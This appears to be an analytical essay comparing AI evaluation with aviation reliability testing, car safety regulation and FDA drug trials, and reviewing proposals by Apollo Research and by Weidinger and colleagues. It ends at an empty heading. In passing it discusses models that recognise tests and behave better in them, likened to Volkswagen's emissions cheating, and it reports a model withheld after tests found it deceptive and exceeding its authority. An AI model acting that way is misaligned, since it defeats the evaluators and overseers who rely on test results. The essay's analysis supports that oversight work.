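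Aviation is much further along than AI evaluation, but it isn't quite "ready for law" in Apollo's sense, because the consequences of a result are not fully settled in advance. The regulation states an aim and the guidance describes a way to meet it, but an official still has to decide whether the evidence is convincing. If lawmakers waited for AI tests that made this judgment unnecessary, they would be waiting for something that aviation regulation works without.

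### What a clean run of tests can show

Apollo's guarantee of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean trials drawn from normal use. This follows from a general rule that when *n* trials produce no bad outcomes, the 95% upper limit on *p*, the probability of a bad outcome in each trial, is about 3/*n*. If *p* is the same for every trial and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher value would make a clean run even less likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

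One bad outcome raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester who sees one needs about 47,000 trials to support Apollo's figure.

To support a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours without one. A single airplane flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to fly that long. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft, after 30 years and 100 million hours without a catastrophic failure, would support a limit of 3 in 100 million, which is 30 times too high.

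Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. They find that an observer with no prior opinion should give a system that has run for *t* hours without failure an even chance of running for another *t* hours before it fails. For example, a program that has run failure-free for 1,000 hours is as likely as not to fail within the next 1,000. Someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but is willing to test for only 1,000 hours, must believe before the test that the system is that reliable.

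AI testers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. If a trial costs one cent, 30,000 trials cost $300 and 3 billion cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheaper computing had already made very long simulated tests feasible for ordinary software. With that many trials possible, the main doubts are whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers can recognize a wrong one.

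Tests of language models break most of the assumptions behind 3/*n*:

- **Independence.** A tester might take 300 prompts and run each 100 times. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the prompt, those 30,000 runs are worth about 300 trials, and the limit is 1 in 100.
- **Normal use.** The trials must be a random sample of the situations the system will meet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and much less so at another. A developer who tests on last year's conversations learns little about customers who start using the model as an agent.
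- **An unchanged system.** If a bad outcome leads the developer to retrain the model, the count has to start again. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini say there is no limit to how much worse it might make the system.
- **Reliable grading.** If the grader misses half of the bad outcomes, the true limit is 6/*n*.
- **The same behavior in tests as in use.** A wing bends the same way whether or not it is in a test rig. If a model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, 30,000 clean trials put a limit on its rate of bad behavior when it believes somebody is testing it.

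More trials would not repair the last of these, or an unrepresentative sample. They would produce a narrower limit on the wrong rate.

### Why aviation does not measure its software

Software is the part of an airplane most like an AI system, and aviation gave up on assigning it failure probabilities. Engineers can measure how fast a mechanical part wears out, but a program's faults are present from the start and cause a failure when an input reaches one of them. Engineers can also overload a metal beam and infer that it will hold under lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks this continuity, so a program that handles two similar inputs correctly may fail on one between them. Language models have a similar weakness, as their sensitivity to prompt format showed.

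In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined three ways of showing that software meets aviation's targets. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The simplest method is to run the program and wait for it to fail. At the target rate, a single copy would run for over 1.1 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies would still need 114 years. Slow systems can be tested much faster. If a program receives one input a month in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 16 days. This exception doesn't cover a flight control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

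A second method is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. They fitted a curve and calculated that the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs cause failures less often, so each takes longer to find than the last, and removing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A developer who patches a language model after each successful attack should expect similar diminishing returns, and a patch may also change the model's behavior elsewhere.

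The third method copies the redundancy that works for hardware. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system uses the output that the majority agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave 27 versions of a program a million test inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testers also can't establish independence at the level they need. If shared failures happen once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show none. An AI developer faces the same problem if it has two safeguards that each miss 1 attack in 1,000 and claims that together they miss 1 in a million. An attack that gets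 past one safeguard may well get past the other.

Aviation uses a standard called DO-178, from the industry body RTCA, which covers how developers write and check software. Its 1985 edition, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, sets no numerical targets for software errors because no method of estimating them was trustworthy enough for certification. In 1988 the FAA likewise said that nobody could feasibly assess how many errors remained in a program after testing.

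Later editions of DO-178 sort software into five levels, from A to E, according to the harm a failure could cause. Developers write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements and test it against them, and the work becomes more demanding as the potential harm increases. At level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. The FAA calls this general approach development assurance, and accepts it for complex systems because testing every state of such a system may be impossible.

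Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding an extremely low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They did not think a good process could substitute for that proof. If a company has used the same method on eight programs and all eight met the target, an observer with no prior opinion should give the ninth a 9 in 10 chance of meeting it. That is far from near-certainty, and it assumes the ninth program resembles the others.

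In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that some people had called their summary of the standard a caricature. They also reported that some practitioners they respected thought putting probabilities on design faults was a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Others used their argument to defend DO-178, since a regulator can't be wrong to omit a proof that is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between two sets of practices still means asking which would lead to fewer accidents, and complained that hardly anyone was collecting the evidence. For instance, nobody recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Not all other industries have followed aviation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most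 critical software, while stating that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

The FAA's best defense is the safety record, but that record reflects the software, the backup systems and the pilots together, so it is weaker evidence of how much DO-178 contributes by itself.

DO-178 would be difficult to apply to a language model because the standard relies on code that people can trace to written requirements. Developers train a language model on examples, and no line of it corresponds to a rule such as "do not help with weapons". They can keep good records of the training data and tests, and can apply the standard's methods to the ordinary software around the model, but the model itself lacks the structure that the central checks require. Aviation's experience therefore helps AI evaluators more with backup systems and failures with a common cause than with Apollo's main question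 of how far to trust a test of the model.

Designers can also avoid needing such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1991 draft guide from the British nuclear inspectorate, under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection. Apollo's illustrative guarantee happens to use the same figure. An AI developer could likewise assume a failure rate no lower than 1 in 10,000 for the model and rely on other barriers to reduce the risk further, provided the barriers did not fail for the same reasons.

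### What a plane can do and what a model cannot

A commenter on LessWrong thought the comparison with aviation failed at a more basic level. An aircraft maker wants to know whether a plane can safely fly a given distance, and doesn't need to find the distance it could never exceed under any circumstances. Many AI evaluations are meant to find that kind of upper limit on capability.

Another comment developed the point, arguing that few existing safety standards require proof that no dangerous setup exists. It said airplanes are safe because engineers know the conditions in which they must work, design for those conditions and keep the airplanes within them, not because somebody has worked out the most explosive an airplane could be. The Apollo author who replied called the explosion example a strawman and said a relevant upper bound would be, for example, that the wing material breaks on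 average once in 10 million flight miles within a certain temperature range.

(At 500 miles an hour, that is once in 20,000 flight hours, about 50,000 times more often than the FAA permits for a catastrophic failure. The author was presumably illustrating the form of the claim.)

The reply is right that aviation makes negative claims, such as that a catastrophic failure is not expected in the life of all airplanes of a type. But this claim limits how often a failure happens, and the FAA makes it conditional on the manufacturer building the airplane to the approved design and the airline operating and maintaining it by approved procedures. The gusts of wind that could break a wing occur by chance, whereas a person misusing a model chooses the prompt. The comparison therefore suits tests of tendencies much better than dangerous-capability evaluations. Security engineering would be a closer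 comparison for those evaluations, because its testers assume an intelligent opponent.

The remaining disagreement was about operating limits. The reader thought that temperature, humidity, pressure, speed and the number of armed terrorists on board probably captured most of what matters about an airplane's environment, while a language model's environment varies in many ways. Apollo's author agreed that airplanes are simpler but thought that evaluators should still try to capture most of the variation, even if that required more complicated tests. Too much variation would be a reason to pursue other lines of research as well. The reader answered that people could also restrict the environment, as they do by not submerging wings in water. Developers could likewise keep a model out of situations where they can't guarantee its behavior.

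FAA practice mostly supports the reader. Manufacturers must show that equipment works throughout the operating limits in the flight manual, and certification standards cap the severity of the weather that manufacturers must consider. Five variables are too few, since the FAA also lists vibration, lightning, radio interference and spilled fluids, but engineers can measure each one and reproduce it in a laboratory.

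The FAA also does not ask for failure probabilities in situations that are too varied to analyze. An emergency evacuation depends on so many factors that the agency instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability for equipment such as escape slides and emergency lighting. It considers a numerical probability of pilot error infeasible to calculate, so manufacturers have to show that the crew will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. AI evaluators could follow that example for open-ended conversations and reserve failure rates for narrow uses, such as sorting insurance claims, where they can sample the inputs.

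Operating limits also need someone to enforce them. Airlines and licensed pilots keep an airplane within the limits in its flight manual, and can lose their permission to fly if they don't. A company that runs a model on its own computers can similarly restrict the model's tools and block some requests, though it may not know what a user intends. If a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, a user can remove those restrictions, and a safety claim that depended on them then no longer applies to that copy.

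## Three lessons from cars, aircraft and drugs: the proposal by Weidinger, Raji and colleagues

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from the testing of cars, aircraft, drugs and other products: tests must track how a product performs in real use, testers must keep refining their measurements, and somebody has to build institutions to do the work. The proposal has no stages, so it avoids a difficulty for a model that puts failure statistics before laws, since aviation regulators wrote laws decades before they had those statistics. Its authors come from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Hugging Face and other AI organizations, and from three universities. The paper appeared in March 2025, and the US National Academy of Engineering published it in *The Bridge* the next month.

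### What a science of evaluation needs

According to Weidinger and colleagues, scientists have theories about what they study and can turn them into testable hypotheses. Their instruments give consistent results that hold beyond the experiment. Over time, scientists improve these instruments and learn something new by doing so, as physicists did with thermometers.

Car safety meets these criteria fairly well. Engineers hold that a person is more likely to survive a crash if something slows the body gradually, so a steering column that absorbs energy when the driver hits it should reduce driver deaths in frontal crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, checked this against crash records. The agency's report *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) gives the result as 12.1% fewer deaths.

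Weidinger and colleagues contrast this kind of work with static AI benchmarks, which researchers build quickly and expect to become much less useful within months. A new benchmark doesn't necessarily refine the last one. If its designers change the questions, the grading and the skill being tested all at once, nobody can tell what was wrong with the old scores.

Theory is the first criterion Weidinger, Raji and colleagues give, but none of their three lessons includes it. This is a serious omission, because theory lets a car maker predict from a few crash tests how a car will protect people in crashes it has not been tested in.

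### Testing for real use

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues argue that evaluation made other products safer because it tracked real risks. Testers can find some risks before they cause harm, as aircraft designers do by running simulations before anyone flies, and risks found early are cheaper to fix. But some harms appear only in use, so developers also need to monitor a product after release, as drug regulators do with side effects.

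For evidence on AI, they cite *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024) by Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, including Weidinger. They write that by December 2023, less than 6% of evaluations accounted for how people interact with AI systems, and less than 10% considered the wider context. These categories come from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which separates tests of a model's capabilities from studies of people using it and studies of its effects on society. Rauh and colleagues found a little over 200 evaluations, so the percentages amount to about a dozen studies of interaction and about 20 of wider context. They found only four evaluations of audio output and none of video.

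These figures are dated, since the review covered English-language publications from January 2018 to 15 December 2023. It included only safety evaluations, although Weidinger and colleagues describe them as generative AI evaluations in general. It also counted a short list of test questions as much as a long study of users, so the shares are better evidence of where researchers put their effort than of how much they knew. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) describes a similar gap. Tests with several turns of conversation were scarce and tended to assume a malicious user, though some researchers had begun to study logs of real conversations.

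Studies of users can reverse a choice of model based on a benchmark. Suppose chatbot A answers 4% of questions falsely and chatbot B 6%, so a benchmark of factual accuracy favors A. But A's answers sound so confident that users believe 90% of the false ones, while B's express enough doubt that users believe only 30%. A leaves its users with a false belief after 3.6% of questions, and B after 1.8%. These numbers are invented, but Weidinger and colleagues make the same general point about misinformation. They add that testers also have to study the systems around the model to learn how far a falsehood spreads.

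Weidinger, Raji and colleagues want developers to connect early tests with later monitoring in a feedback loop. For instance, a model's code may pass a benchmark because it runs correctly, but the developer may learn after release that users often misunderstand and misapply it. The developer can then add a test of how readable the code is. The researchers see some promise in Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying how people use its models, and in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' tasks.

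### From bad drivers to crashworthy cars

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues use cars as their main example of refining what to measure. They write that the industry at first blamed accidents on human error, and the response was driver education, licenses and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept increasing, and attention turned to seat belts and car design. People began to judge cars by their crashworthiness, or how well they protect people in a crash, and to hold manufacturers responsible for it. In Europe, the idea later expanded to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

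Kahane's history of side-impact protection gives more detail on how a test changes a product. The original US standard required a static test of how well doors resist crushing. Manufacturers put beams in the doors, which mainly help when the side of a car hits a tree or a pole. In the 1990s NHTSA added a dynamic test with a dummy. Manufacturers added structure and padding, some of it before the rule, which mainly help when another vehicle hits the occupant's side of the car. If AI developers respond to tests in the same way, the choice of benchmark will determine which harms they work on.

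Frontal air bags also needed correction. They protect nearly everyone aged 13 and over, but some designs from before 2007 could endanger younger children, a harm that an average over all passengers would have hidden. Newer designs can switch the bag off or deploy it less dangerously.

AI researchers have sometimes reused a measurement where they needed to refine it. Rauh and colleagues describe how researchers adopted Winogender and WinoBias as general tests of bias in language models, although both benchmarks were built for the narrow problem of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Researchers also applied the underlying idea of linking gender to occupation to image generators. Of the 95 evaluations of unfair representation and toxic content in the review, 23% measured bias through associations between two genders and occupations, so a model could do well on all of these and still disparage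 people for their age or religion.

### Checking the lives saved

Weidinger and colleagues support their lesson about institutions with two figures. Ralph Nader, who campaigned for the 1966 act that led to NHTSA, claimed in 1985 that programs emphasizing engineering safety had saved more than 150,000 lives. A 2015 NHTSA report put the number of lives saved between 1960 and 2012 at 613,501. Weidinger and colleagues describe this as a continuation of the trend.

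The 613,501 is correct, although Weidinger and colleagues cite Britannica's biography of Samuel Hopkins Adams, who campaigned for food and drug laws. The number comes from Kahane. Nobody can count people who didn't die, so he estimated them from 82 NHTSA studies of individual standards and technologies, which compared vehicles with those built just before the technology arrived. He illustrates the method with 1,000 unbelted drivers killed in frontal collisions with other vehicles:

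| Equipment | Reduction in deaths | Drivers killed | Lives saved by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 car, no belt worn | – | 1,000 | – |
| Energy-absorbing steering column added | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Lap and shoulder belt added | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Frontal air bag added | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

He worked backwards from real deaths in modern cars, such as the 381, removing one technology after another and calculating how many more people would have died. The order of removal affects the share he credits to each technology but not the total.

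Kahane's annual estimates add up to 61,197 lives by the end of 1985, about two-fifths of Nader's figure, and don't pass 150,000 until 1993. Nader may have counted other programs, so the two men's figures don't necessarily conflict, but they don't form a single trend.

The larger figure is also weaker evidence for regulation than it looks, because it counts lives saved by equipment that manufacturers installed before any standard required it, and by some improvements that were never compulsory. According to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), technologies that protect people in a crash account for 561,460 of the lives saved, and seat belts alone for 329,715. Belts save only people who wear them, and the largest rise in lives saved, from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988, came when states passed laws that made people buckle the belts already in their cars.

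Drivers' behavior still mattered after engineers began to measure crashworthiness. Occupant deaths per mile driven fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction to vehicle technology, including greater use of belts, and a 57% reduction to everything else, such as safer roads, less drunk driving, better emergency medicine and changes in who drives. (The two reductions multiply, leaving 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19%, of the original rate.) Drivers and vehicles were both worth studying, and AI evaluators likewise have reason to keep studying a model's users as their measurements of the model improve.

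The report also shows how a target limits what people count. Of the 613,501 people saved, 610,566 were inside cars or light trucks. The other 2,935 were pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and Kahane credits better brakes and stability control with saving all of them. His list of technologies includes nothing that makes a car less harmful to someone it hits.

### Institutions and what they cost

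Nader gave much of the credit to enforcement. NHTSA regularly measured features such as braking and handling, and by the early 1980s its work had led to recalls of millions of defective vehicles and tires. For AI, Weidinger and colleagues ask for milder measures, mainly investment, shared tools and transparency. They list leaderboards and testing software from Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Stanford and MLCommons, and government efforts such as Inspect, the British institute's testing platform, but none of these can force a recall.

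Weidinger, Raji and colleagues cite HELM, Stanford's broad set of benchmarks for language models, to show that open evaluation is expensive. Running it once on the 30 models assessed in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 20,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for the open ones. This was even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the HELM researchers run their models for free. Older benchmarks such as SQuAD, a reading test, ran on a laptop in a few hours.

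These costs are for 2022 models and don't indicate what testing a current model would cost. They were modest even then. A hundred chips can supply 20,000 hours of computing in just over eight days, which would cost $40,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The whole run would have cost less than half of the smallest grant Open Philanthropy offered in 2025. HELM is also the cheap kind of evaluation, in which a computer sends prompts to a model. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues also want long studies of people and monitoring after release, but they don't estimate what those would cost.

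Some norms take little effort to adopt. Model Cards, a 2019 template for describing a model, calls for developers to report results separately for different demographic groups, and Weidinger and colleagues say that this practice became more common as a result. Separate reporting would let testers catch a harm like that of the early air bags. But developers are free to leave sections of the template blank.

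### Where AI differs from other products

Weidinger and colleagues concede that generative AI differs from cars, aircraft and drugs in three ways. Developers deliberately leave open what a system is for, so testers end up with vague targets such as "general intelligence". The same input can produce different outputs, and outputs are hard to trace back to choices about training data or design. People can also interact socially with a system over a long time, with risks that develop in unexpected ways. Weidinger and colleagues respond with a behavioral approach, in which testers treat the system as a black box and study what it does in particular real settings.

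This approach works best for variable outputs, because testers can run the same input many times and report a rate. NHTSA's statisticians similarly use deaths alone to estimate how well a belt works. But they study parts that stay much the same, and Kahane reports that the effectiveness of belts, frontal air bags and electronic stability control remained quite stable in follow-up studies. A rate measured on one version of a language model may not hold for the next. A black-box test also doesn't explain why a failure happened.

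Open-ended use is harder to evaluate because testers who decide to study real settings still have to choose which ones. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can assess every use and that the choice involves value judgments. They suggest starting with high-risk areas such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable people. That would work for a hospital's chatbot, but less well for a general model that people can use for purposes the developer never considered.

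Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) deal more directly with vague targets in *Position*, which shares two authors with the proposal. They want evaluators to settle what they are measuring, and why, before deciding how. One of their examples is memorization, which evaluators may define in a way that doesn't match the definitions most relevant to copyright. A tester who counted only exact copies, for instance, would miss a passage with a few words changed.

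For long social interactions, the behavioral approach suggests the right kind of study, but the results may come too late. NHTSA's 2004 report on lives saved left out electronic stability control, which was already available in 2002, because cars equipped with it hadn't been on the road long enough. A year-long study of people with an AI companion may likewise end after the developer has replaced the model. AI developers can collect data much faster than car makers, but they are less able to recognize harm. NHTSA has kept a census of fatal crashes since 1975, but there is no comparable record of people who slowly become dependent on a chatbot.

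The list by Weidinger and colleagues omits evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A black-box tester has no way to find out how such a model would behave outside the test. In a similar case, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. The monitoring that Weidinger and colleagues recommend could expose a model in the same way, provided that someone can see the harm when it happens.

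### A loop instead of stages

Apollo Research describes phases with dates and a point at which a field is "ready for law", whereas Weidinger and colleagues describe properties a field can have to varying degrees and a feedback loop developers can start immediately. They call AI evaluation "not yet mature", but set no date or threshold for maturity.

American car safety fits the loop better than it fits the stages. Congress passed the safety act in 1966, the first federal standards date from 1968, and NHTSA began to evaluate their effects in 1975. Regulators learned how well the standards worked from cars built to meet them.

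Car safety testers also used data on deaths to refine their tests. Kahane counts 1,712,855 deaths of car and light truck occupants between 1960 and 2012. Nobody can use deaths to refine a test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons. Testers would have to check the test against something short of the harm, such as an experiment on whether novices can carry out harmless versions of the laboratory steps, and then argue that the result holds for the dangerous version.

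The proposal also lacks a rule for deciding when evidence is good enough. A developer could monitor its users, revise its benchmarks every year and pay for an outside institute, and still not know whether its next model was safe enough to release.

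## Clinical trials as a model for testing AI

Drug regulation has a rule for when evidence is good enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. According to *Step 3*, an FDA guide to clinical research, a company needs adequate data from two large, controlled trials before it applies to sell a drug. In a controlled trial, researchers compare people who get a treatment with similar people who don't.

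Some people who want to test AI like drugs want a regulator that can block a product's release. Others want the trials themselves, which researchers can run with or without such a regulator.

### From animals to approval

A company begins with laboratory and animal tests. It sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, and FDA staff have 30 days to review them. They can impose a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, if the investigators aren't qualified, or if the application says too little about the dangers. Human trials then usually run in three phases, which the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, defines by their purpose and size:

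| Stage | Question | People | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Is the drug safe enough to try on a person? | None | – |
| Phase 1 | How does the body handle it, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? | About 20 to 80 | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work for a particular disease, and what are the common short-term side effects? | Up to several hundred | About 33% |
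| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks, and what should the label tell doctors? | Several hundred to several thousand | About 25–30% |
| After release | What rare or slow harms did the trials miss? | Everyone who takes it | – |

The FDA's percentages imply that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Under the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, officials may also halt a Phase 2 or 3 trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives".

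At the approval stage, reviewers consider whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the label is right, and whether the factory can make the drug reliably, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* adds that reviewers may ask for more studies, and the company can then do them, give up or appeal.

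Clinical trials proceed in phases, giving a drug to more people only as evidence about it accumulates. If a drug badly harms one person in ten, a trial of 50 volunteers will almost certainly detect this before thousands of people have taken it. But a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000. Trials are also short, and they leave out many kinds of people who will later take the drug.

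Regulators keep monitoring medical products after release. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials added a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Reports can also change pre-release testing. After a database of problems with medical devices revealed failures linked to patients' race, health officials issued guidance on whom to include in trials of new devices.

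### Who had to prove what

The first federal drug law, the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, banned mislabeled and adulterated medicines but did not require companies to submit evidence before selling a drug. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how hard this made the government's job. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims that a medicine worked. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only if the seller intended to defraud. When the government prosecuted the seller of Banbar, a horsetail extract for diabetes, it produced death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury sided with the seller.

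In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed 107 people. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But if the FDA did not act on an application in time, the drug was approved automatically.

Congress closed that gap in 1962, after the sleeping pill thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. From then on, the FDA had to approve each drug explicitly, and manufacturers had to prove in well-controlled studies that it worked. In 1966 the agency commissioned a review of 4,000 drugs it had approved on the basis of safety alone.

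Controlled studies became a legal requirement 56 years after the first drug law, coincidentally the same gap as between America's first aviation act and its first numerical limits on aircraft failures. Meadows quotes an FDA official saying that controlled trials "were still developing" before 1962. This history fits poorly with the order of Apollo Research's stages, because the law did much to make controlled trials standard.

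Weidinger and colleagues tell this history in the wrong order. They write that campaigning by the chemist Harvey Wiley and others led to the 1938 act, that the act led to the creation of the FDA, and that Wiley's team at the FDA then fed suspected poisons to volunteers known as the "Poison Squad". The experiments began on 20 December 1902 at the Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, according to Junod's *The Poison Squad Revisited* (2002). According to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, Wiley campaigned for the act of 1906, left the government in 1912 and died in 1930. The agency took its present name that same year, eight years before the 1938 act.

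The mistake matters because Weidinger and colleagues use the Poison Squad to show what a central testing agency makes possible. The example still supports that point, since the Bureau was a central agency and Congress gave it $5,000 for the work. But the Bureau ran the experiments before it had a food and drug law to enforce, and the publicity helped to get one passed.

The experiments were weaker as science. Teams of twelve young men ate large doses of borax, formaldehyde and other preservatives. They reported temporary ill effects but finished in fine health, and people came to credit the regular, nutritious meals. A researcher needs a second group eating the same meals without preservatives to separate the two effects. A professor who led efforts to reproduce the results disputed some of Wiley's conclusions. The episode supports the LessWrong reader who told Apollo Research that a frightening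 demonstration can move a government to act before the science is settled.

### Calls for an FDA for AI

In May 2023 the AI researcher Gary Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license AI much as the FDA approves drugs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examined what regulators could learn from the FDA. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton took up the idea in October 2026, saying that drug companies have to convince the FDA with "about $1 billion worth of work" and that this is the least society should ask of AI (Entrepreneur, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

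The main argument for copying the FDA is that someone other than the developer would decide whether a model is released. OpenAI recently held back a model after tests found that it was deceptive and exceeded its authority, but OpenAI made that decision itself, and a competitor with the same results could have released the model. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites drug trials as an example of the independent verification that AI lacks. Drug companies pay for and run their own trials, so the independence comes from officials who can reject the design, examine the data and refuse approval. The Banbar case adds a practical reason to require approval before sale, because a regulator who has to prove harm afterward may fail even with death certificates as evidence.

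The oldest objection is delay. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says it takes 12 to 15 years to get from laboratory to patient, and asserts, without giving figures, that slow approvals cause more deaths than hasty ones would. This is a serious argument against copying the FDA's timetable, but not against every kind of approval.

A stronger objection is that AI, as a product, is poorly suited to FDA-style licensing. Carpenter (2024) lists several mismatches for the most advanced models, including the difficulty of defining what the regulator is approving and deep uncertainty about the harms. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, doubts that a single body could cover such a wide range of risks and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a fundamental technology.

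The FDA avoids much of this difficulty by judging a drug for a stated use. A drug too toxic for treating headaches can be acceptable for treating cancer. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* asks what "proven safe" would mean and who would define it. That is a good question for Hinton, but the FDA itself asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its known risks in a particular group of patients, rather than for proof that the drug is safe in general. An AI regulator could do the same for a model that reads X-rays. For a general-purpose model, it would have to approve a list of uses and find a way to keep users to it.

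Medical AI systems have patients, a purpose and a measurable outcome, so the analogy with clinical trials is close, and proposals for AI in medicine are the most developed. In June 2025, DIA Global Forum's *AI in Drug Development* called for AI systems that affect clinical decisions or patients' outcomes to be tested in randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Clinical Leader (2026) presents four phases for hospitals. In the first, the tool runs where it cannot influence anyone's care.

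The clinical trial model is weakest for deliberate misuse. As *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out, drug development isn't designed to catch people who would use a drug against others. A Phase 3 trial measures a drug's effects on the people who take it. If someone uses an AI model to make a weapon, the victims are other people, and the user will not report the harm.

An approval system also needs published requirements. In June 2026, as the US government was restricting the release of new models, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that nobody knew what a developer had to show to get permission. A drug company at least knows it needs those two trials.

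### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used the clinical trial method to study one kind of AI misuse. They asked whether language models help beginners carry out laboratory work resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless stand-ins. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers, had argued that capability tests stop being reassuring once models pass them.

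A statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. They worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, without a protocol or a teacher. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that would otherwise block some answers.

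Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group has more talented people. Hong and colleagues also registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. This blinding proved useful when the researchers lowered the threshold for success on one task after the sessions had ended. If they had known who was in which group, a reader might suspect them of choosing the threshold to suit the result.

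The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) did so. More of the language-model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among people who had attended nearly every session, but the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so this is fairly weak evidence.

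After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with language models had 1.4 times the success rate of those without on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through the work, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

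Language models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, so the small effect suggests that benchmark scores may not predict how much the models help people in practice. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Poor elicitation may also have contributed, since two-fifths of the people with language models never uploaded a picture. However, heavier users did no better at growing cells.

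### What the trial could have detected

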